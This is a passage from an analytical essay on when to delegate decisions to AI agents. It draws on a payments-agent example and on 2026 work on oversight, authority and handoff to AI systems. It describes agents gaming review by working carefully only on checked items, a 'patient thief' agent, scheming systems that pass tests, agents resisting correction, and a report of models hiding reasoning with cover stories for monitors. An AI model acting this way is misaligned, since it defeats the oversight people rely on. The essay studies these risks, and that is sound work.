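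People's stated trust in a system may not match how they use it. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) describes earlier research in which people said they trusted a system more after getting information about its performance, but their use of it didn't reflect this. The students might similarly say that they want to approve every email, then hardly read the emails.

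Delegation regret matters for the agent's record too. Suppose 95 of the agent's last 100 payments were correct, but it made ten of those 95 without an approval that the owner would have insisted on. Its success rate is 95% if she counts every correct payment, but 85% if she excludes those ten. Armesto and Kolb recommend scoring correctness and authorisation separately, because more reasoning might improve the agent's answers without helping it recognise when it needs permission.

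### Whose success is it?

A good record may also owe a lot to the people who correct the agent. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, distinguishes an agent's raw success rate, before anybody corrects its work, from the corrected success rate of the work that finally goes out. If a reviewer checks a share *k* of the work and catches a share *c* of the errors in it, then

corrected = raw + (1 − raw) × *c* × *k*.

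In a software workflow that Azevedo reconstructed, one stage had a raw success rate of 0.62 and a corrected rate of 0.90. At the joinery firm, this would mean that the agent gets 62 of every 100 payments right and the bookkeeper corrects 28 of the 38 mistakes. The owner sees 90 correct payments on her statement. If she concludes that the agent no longer needs checking and moves the bookkeeper to other work, only 62 of every 100 payments will be correct.

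The corrections also hide declines in the agent's own accuracy. If an update lowers its raw rate from 62 to 50 and the bookkeeper still catches the same share of mistakes, the number of correct payments falls only from 90 to about 87. In Azevedo's simulations, a rule that granted authority based on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

By the same formula, a weak agent needs a lot of checking. Suppose the agent gets 55% of payments right before review, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the work she checks, and the owner wants 80% of payments to be correct. The reviewer then has to check about 85% of all payments, so the owner would save very little by delegating.

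Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction. This is hard because the bookkeeper's notes include only the mistakes she caught. From them, the owner would conclude that the agent got 72 payments right by itself, when it got 62. To find the other ten mistakes, the owner has to audit a random sample thoroughly or wait for suppliers to complain.

*Minimal Oversight* also proposes a formula for how much of each kind of work to delegate, which is less convincing. The share is proportional to

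*s*√(*s*(1 − *s*)),

up to a maximum, where *s* is the agent's raw success rate on that kind of work. This is largest when *s* is 0.75 and falls to zero as *s* approaches 1. The agent would therefore get less than a third as much of the work it does correctly 99% of the time as of the work it does correctly 75% of the time. That might be a sensible way to distribute a reviewer's attention, since there is little to catch in nearly perfect work, but Azevedo defines the quantity as the share of the work that the agent handles.

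The simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, so they check the algebra more than they show whether the theory holds in practice. They also assume that agents don't adapt to review. If the payments agent could tell which invoices the bookkeeper was going to check, it could handle those carefully and neglect the rest. To prevent this, she should choose her sample at random, after the agent has committed to a decision.

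### When evidence runs out

An agent's record can stop being relevant even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that currently supports it. Evidence counts only if it is still valid and applies to the present situation. The principal sets the maximum authority, and the agent's actual authority rises and falls within that limit.

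Shajari's main example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If prices suddenly become very volatile, those tests no longer apply, even though nobody has changed the model or its permissions. The agent's authority then shrinks automatically. It might have to trade in smaller amounts, get a person's approval for each trade, or only give advice. It can regain its authority when conditions return to normal or new evidence covers the volatile ones.

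An agent's authority may change after it gets permission but before it acts. For example, the agent's limit might fall while an approved large order waits in a queue. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. A checkpoint just before the trade rejects an order approved under version 41 if the current version is 42, and the agent has to apply again. This checkpoint has to be outside the agent's control, since an agent that resists correction would also have reason to resist losing its authority.

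At the joinery firm, the year of clean payments is evidence about one version of the agent, the suppliers it dealt with and the frauds people tried that year. If the vendor installs a new model, the owner shouldn't assume that the record still applies. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue more broadly in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that success or failure depends on the model together with its surrounding software, its environment and the people who give it authority, so a change to the agent's tools may matter as much as a change to its model.

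Shajari tested the scheme with a simulated broker and doesn't claim that it prevents harm in general. The scheme can withdraw authority only if somebody has listed the assumptions behind the evidence and can observe when one fails. For example, if nobody realised that the agent's good record depended on one careful supplier who always phoned about changes of bank account, the agent will keep its authority when that supplier retires.

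For gradual decline, Azevedo estimates how long an agent can work before somebody needs to step in. In the reconstructed workflow, the best achievable success rate was about 0.86 and the target was 0.75. After a deduction of 0.046 for the complexity of the work, this left a margin of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 in each period, the margin lasts

0.064/0.012 ≈ 5.3 periods.

In simulations, the formula overestimated these times by about 20%, so it would be wise to check earlier. It also assumes a steady decline, but a faulty update could use up the whole margin in a day.

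### Widening authority

Zhu and Cai recommend expanding what an agent may do only where evidence shows that its authority has clear limits and that people can detect its failures and recover from them. They point out that one successful attempt shows a system can do something but is little evidence about rare failures. A widely used measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, is also a poor guide to how long someone can safely leave it unattended, since many uses require a much higher success rate.

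The owner also needs evidence about the kind of decision she is about to hand over. Seven hundred clean payments of around £200 don't show that the agent would handle £20,000 payments as well. Larger payments may attract better fraudsters, and an agent with bad goals has more to gain from them. She could have the agent propose large payments for a few months while she makes the decisions, and compare its choices with hers. This would test its judgement of invoices, but not what it would do if it controlled the money.

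Suppose she instead starts the agent on a limit of £500 a month and doubles it after every clean month. After ten clean months the limit is £512,000. This record doesn't distinguish an honest agent from a patient thief, who has every reason to behave perfectly until the limit is high enough. A fixed ceiling at a sum the firm could afford to lose would limit the damage from either kind of agent, and she could raise it when she had evidence that a patient thief would find hard to fake.

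## What would have to be true before handing over most decisions?

The owner of the joinery firm can hand over one kind of payment at a time. AI companies, and perhaps governments, may face the much larger choice of whether to delegate most of the important decisions to AI systems, including how to build those systems' successors. People who work on AI safety call this kind of delegation a handoff.

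### What would people be giving up?

People can give up the decisions, the ability to take them back, or both. If the payments agent pays every bill but the owner can phone the bank and have its access cancelled immediately, she has handed over only the decisions. If she instead approves every payment but the agent runs the firm's network and keeps all the passwords, it could lock her out. She still makes the decisions, but she depends on the agent not to turn against her and gets little in return. An AI company could end up in this position if its models handled its security and designed the next model while executives still signed every plan.

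Before a principal hands decisions to an agent, she needs to know that it will choose well. A charity might hire a director who never lies to the trustees and would leave at once if they asked, and still regret it because the director takes bigger risks than they would. If the principal is also going to give up the power to take decisions back, she first needs to know that the agent won't abuse its position.

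People can't always tell when they have lost the ability to take decisions back. A company's staff could ruin it if they all acted together, but its shareholders rarely worry about this because employees have different interests, watch one another and can go to prison. Thousands of copies of one AI model, however, might share a fault. So it matters how many systems would have to go wrong together before people could no longer recover, and who else would notice.

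A principal can also hand over decisions without meaning to. Suppose a minister reads an AI system's briefing on each of 100 proposals, ten of which are bad, and rejects a bad one only if its flaw appears in the briefing. If nine of the ten flaws appear, one bad proposal gets through and she signs 91 in total. If only two appear, eight get through and she signs 98. She may feel equally in charge in both cases.

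*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that, for every important choice, the agent should state what would have made it choose differently, so that approval is more than a formality. For example, the payments agent might record that it would have phoned the supplier if the account number had been new. A second person could then change the number in a test and see whether the agent phones. This would expose an explanation that the agent made up to get approval. It wouldn't help the minister with a flaw that the briefing never mentioned, so she would also need a source of information that the agent doesn't control.

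### Handing over to the systems that build the next ones

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out conditions for an almost complete handoff by a company with little time to prepare. The company's AI systems would take over nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and deciding strategy. People would keep control of long-run questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

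The systems would need to be about as good as the best human experts at safety research, and at strategy and philosophy, where they would get little or no feedback on their mistakes. They would have to accept correction and shutdown through an official channel, follow instructions, never try to seize power, and preserve resources and influence to hand back to people. Redwood's baseline for alignment is a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers. The systems would also have to stay aligned as they learned more and influenced one another. Redwood imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, so that each does a decade or two of work.

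The first systems don't have to be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors better. Redwood calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose the first generation has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each generation halves that chance for the next, the total risk never reaches 4%, however many generations follow. If each generation instead multiplies it by 1.5, the total risk is about 24% after five generations. Tiling, in which successors just keep the properties they inherited, wouldn't be enough because they have to improve as they become more powerful.

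Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but much less sure how hard it is to reach. It thinks systems given a good start would have a high chance, perhaps over 90%, of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over outside threats. This estimate is an informal judgement, and most of the difficulty is in getting the good start.

### What could count as evidence?

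Redwood suggests several tests. Developers could withhold recent results in a field such as string theory from a system's training, then see whether it rediscovers them. They could run a similar test with unpublished alignment research from organisations such as MIRI. They could give the system real safety work in stages, set it exams, and leave it opportunities to cheat. They could also train some systems under weaker supervision and have more careful judges check the results. If those systems do much worse than their training scores suggested, the real system may have similar faults that even the careful judges can't see.

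Long trials are possible too. If the systems would work on their own for five months after the handoff, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover about four years of human work. But people might need years to check that work. Redwood expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months.

All these tests assume that developers have already ruled out scheming, in which an AI system works against them while pretending to cooperate. A scheming agent that recognises a test could behave well until it has what it wants. Redwood says that avoiding scheming is a large fraction of the difficulty, and leaves it to other work.

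### Why not wait for a more capable system?

Redwood argues for handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, rather than to the most capable ones available. More capable systems are harder to supervise, more likely to scheme and harder to stop if they do. The weaker systems can also decide later whether to hand over to stronger ones, and they would have far more working time than people to investigate whether that was safe.

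A more capable system would work faster, but Redwood thinks the extra speed matters little. Suppose people need three months to prepare for the handoff, and the work after it would take them 20 months. A system that works 20 times as fast would finish that work in a month, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish it in just over a day. The total falls only from four months to about three, because human preparation takes up most of the time.

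Nobody knows the minimum level of ability the systems would need. Redwood guesses that they won't need to learn from as few examples as top human experts do. If they do need to, they might quickly become superhuman by learning that efficiently from far more data than any person could read. An AI system's abilities are also uneven, so by the time its strategic judgement is good enough, it may already be dangerously good at something else. Redwood therefore wants developers to improve the abilities that safety work needs, such as careful reasoning about confusing questions, faster than other abilities.

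### Work that people cannot check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI system that safely does every kind of thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People might still check its work and step in, so this milestone comes before a handoff.

How well people can check an agent's work depends on the kind of work. In some research, progress means improving a measurable score. In ordinary science, people can run another experiment or go through the mathematics. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, where people can check a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. This includes philosophy, long-range forecasting, and parts of alignment research, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for. Experts in these areas often disagree for decades.

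People can judge work by examining it or by asking what produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a good story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent. So as agents become more capable, people need to know more about how and why the agents produce their work.

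Training against imperfect checks can make this worse. Suppose 60% of an agent's reports are sound, and a reviewer accepts all of those and 70% of the flawed ones. She accepts 88% of all reports, and 68% of the accepted ones are sound. If training then teaches the agent to make its flawed reports more convincing, she might accept 95% of those. Her acceptance rate would rise to 98%, but only 61% of the accepted reports would be sound.

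*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests that people don't need to recognise the right answers, as long as they can recognise good ways of improving beliefs. Developers would train agents on questions about which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They would then withhold all information from after 2020 and test whether the agents forecast events better than people and rediscover important results. But this wouldn't show whether the agents do as well on questions that people can't eventually check. One commenter objects that the real danger is subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work. Another points out that the agent may be able to tell which questions people can grade.

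Carlsmith proposes starting with research that experiments can check. Once AI systems can do that well, people could use huge amounts of it to improve their methods for judging research that experiments can't check. For example, the systems could run thousands of debates on questions with known answers to test which formats help non-experts reach the right answer. The plan requires enough time, data, staff and computing power, and adequate ways to evaluate the research, including the conceptual part. It also requires either systems that don't scheme or a way to get safe, expert-level work from systems that do, and Carlsmith finds the second option frightening. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of success but could plausibly fail on any of these requirements.

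### Handing over moral decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further than Redwood and argues for letting AI systems decide moral questions too. The research organisation Forethought published the essay as a personal guest post by a pseudonymous blogger. It argues that AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and much quicker than people. Because past societies made terrible moral mistakes without noticing, and ours is probably making some too, the essay opposes handing over to systems that would preserve today's values. It favours systems that change their values in response to good arguments.

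The essay lists six things to look for before handing over most decisions. The systems should show no sign of scheming, be good at moral philosophy, be willing to revise their values, have coherent preferences, be intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and have done well at lower stakes, such as running a company. Evidence of alignment could come from consistently good behaviour when the systems had important opportunities to misbehave, or from inspecting their motives. People could ask professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans.

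That last test faces Carlsmith's problem. Philosophers often agree about which arguments are clever, but much less about which conclusions are true. Suppose a system that passed the test said people should devote most of their resources to preventing the suffering of wild animals. It might have discovered a moral truth or made a mistake too subtle for anyone to find. The essay suggests that once people are confident of the system's philosophical ability, they could ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true. But a surprising conclusion would give them reason to question that confidence.

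The essay also compares a human veto over a wiser AI system to letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. In chess, everybody agrees on what counts as winning, so Carlsen's results show that he should have the final say. But people who disagree about morality often disagree about what a good result would be.

### Delegating only what people can verify

Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, are mostly concerned with much smaller tasks, which may pass through a long chain of agents. They set five requirements:

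1. The principal keeps reassessing what each agent can do and intends to do.
2. She can change the plan or switch agents partway through.
3. She can trace who did what, so that she can tell incompetence from malice.
4. The arrangements for finding and paying agents still work with very many of them.
5. One agent's failure doesn't bring down the rest.

Their strictest rule is that people should delegate a task only if they can verify the outcome precisely. If they can't, they should split the task until they can verify each part. This works well for a computer program, which people can divide into functions and test separately, but less well for a decision such as whether to build a more powerful successor. The owner of the joinery firm could verify every cost estimate for a new workshop and still not know whether she should move. A handoff of the kind Redwood describes would therefore break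 this rule.

The table compares what the four proposals cover and require.

| Proposal | What people would hand over | Required properties | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Safety research, strategy and building successors | Expert judgement, acceptance of correction, and alignment that lasts and improves | Rediscovery of withheld research, staged real work, traps and long trials, once developers have ruled out scheming |
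| Carlsmith | Alignment research, perhaps with people still checking it | Research at the level of top experts that people can obtain safely | Checks on the work, studies of how behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and inspection of the system's reasoning |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones | Alignment, philosophical skill, openness to new values, coherence and intelligence | Good behaviour despite opportunities to misbehave, inspection of motives, philosophers' opinions and success at lower stakes |
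| Tomašev and colleagues | Tasks with outcomes that people can verify | Competence, limited permissions, traceable responsibility and resistance to failure | Monitoring, tests, formal proofs and verified records of past work |

The proposals disagree most about values. Redwood wants AI systems to keep accepting correction from people, so that people can settle the long-run questions. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to settle those questions badly and wants the systems to overrule them, so a system that fully met one standard could fail the other.

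### A fixed standard or the lesser risk?

Some people would hand decisions over only to AI systems that are trustworthy by a fixed standard. Others would do so whenever it is less dangerous than the alternatives, even if there is a serious chance the systems are scheming. Redwood takes the second view and would hand over at the "indifference point", where people's best guess is that doing so is better than anything else they could do. It warns that handing over at this point might be extremely risky if time is running out. Bentham's Bulldog wants to be sure of alignment first, but makes an exception if the alternative is worse.

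The alternatives include waiting. Suppose handing over today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and another year's work on safety would cut this to 10%. If the year itself carries a 5% risk from other causes, the total risk of waiting is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%,

so people should wait. If the year carries a 15% risk, the total is 23.5%, and they should hand over now. The break-even point is about 11%.

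In principle, it is right to compare the risk of handing over decisions with the risk of keeping them, because a fixed standard could make people refuse a 5% risk and face a 50% one instead. Valuing an agent, in Herrmann and colleagues' sense, is also a comparison. A principal who can't make the decisions well herself may therefore reasonably accept an agent that falls short of the near-perfect alignment needed to delegate every possible decision.

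The people comparing the alternatives may also have created them. Suppose two companies each estimate a 20% risk if they hand over first and a 30% risk if the other does. Each can honestly describe handing over as the lesser risk, even if an agreement to wait would reduce the risk to 5%. A fixed standard is less vulnerable to this problem, especially if both companies adopt it before they are under pressure. Redwood recognises part of the problem, noting that the indifference point depends on whether people can persuade others to act differently.

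A principal who hands decisions to an agent because every alternative is worse may be making the right choice, but she doesn't have justified trust in the agent. Her reasons are mostly about her situation, so they are little evidence that the agent deserves to make those decisions. She should say this openly and keep looking for a better option, because calling the agent trustworthy would discourage the search.

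### When good decisions are not enough

All these standards concern how well the agent would decide. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legitimate authority, people should normally accept an authority if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than using their own judgment would. This is close to the idea of valuing an agent, except that it refers to a person's reasons rather than her preferences. But Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself. The owner may have good reason to obey the agent about fire safety, yet still want to choose her own friends, even if the agent would choose better ones.

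On this view, authority also varies with the subject and the person. An AI system might have authority over maintaining a power grid but not over how a town should commemorate its dead. So no single demonstration of better judgement would entitle the system to make most decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog has a good reply where decisions affect many other people. We don't let children vote, or ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop. We already let elected representatives make most public decisions, and perhaps democracy is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. If billions of future beings would benefit from better decisions, it might be worth some people losing influence. But voters can remove representatives, and this argument depends on the AI systems being right about what would benefit those beings. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this, and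 recommends a legal process through which people could take back control if the handoff comes early.

Another objection is that a series of sensible delegations could leave people powerless. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them. That reason weakens if AI systems do the work instead, even if no system schemes or seizes power.

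Replacing staff with agents could make sense for each firm but leave all of them worse off. Suppose 1,000 firms each gain £100 by doing so, but each replacement costs the owner of every firm £1 by weakening people's influence over the government. Each owner gains £99 from her own decision, but if they all go ahead, each gains £100 and loses £1,000. An owner who asked only whether the agent does the job better than the staff would miss this loss.

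The best reply is that well-aligned AI systems could foresee this and help people prevent it. Redwood's systems, for example, would have instructions to preserve human control. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think people need to keep control, and compares the change to the way each generation gradually replaces the last. On that view, the danger comes from AI systems that care only about profit. Either way, the outcome depends on what the systems value, and competition may favour firms whose agents care least about preserving anyone's influence. In that case, people would need rules that apply to every firm as well as good agents.

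At a meeting with AI researchers in October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood and called for human oversight of decisions about life, liberty and the use of force (InfoVaticana, *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial*, 2026). AFP (2026) reported that he wanted the people who develop AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do. He said the most urgent task was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race*, 2026). If an agent wrongly sends somebody to prison, that person can reasonably expect a human to answer for it, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

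One reply is that responsibility doesn't require a person to make each decision. An employer can be liable for what an employee does, and a company could be liable for its agents in the same way. Putting a person in charge can even make things worse if it creates what Tomašev and colleagues warn against, a "moral crumple zone" in which somebody with no real control is there only to take the blame. They propose that, at certain points in a chain of agents, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Since an agent can't go to prison and may own nothing, that liability would in practice have to fall on the people or company behind it.

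Human control doesn't guarantee accountability either. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from the same computer-generated risk scores in ways that differed by race. The judges didn't have to record reasons that others could check, and the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study. This supports asking both people and agents for checkable reasons. But such reasons don't meet the pope's demand that somebody remain responsible, because they explain a decision without determining who should answer for it.

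### Confidence inside the laboratories

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, researchers have found these models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control. Some insiders think the problem is solvable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

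Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, the companies haven't yet ruled out the behaviour that would make Redwood's tests misleading. The models' abilities also seem uneven in the way Redwood feared. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Other people can check a proof, so this success is weak evidence of the model's judgement on questions where they can't check the answer.

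These are anonymous accounts and not a survey, so they don't show how common the doubts are. People who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies don't express much confidence in their own statements either. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage.

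Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would limit what outsiders could do with the models, but it wouldn't prevent a handoff, because the decisions Redwood has in mind, about research, security and the next model, are made inside the company.
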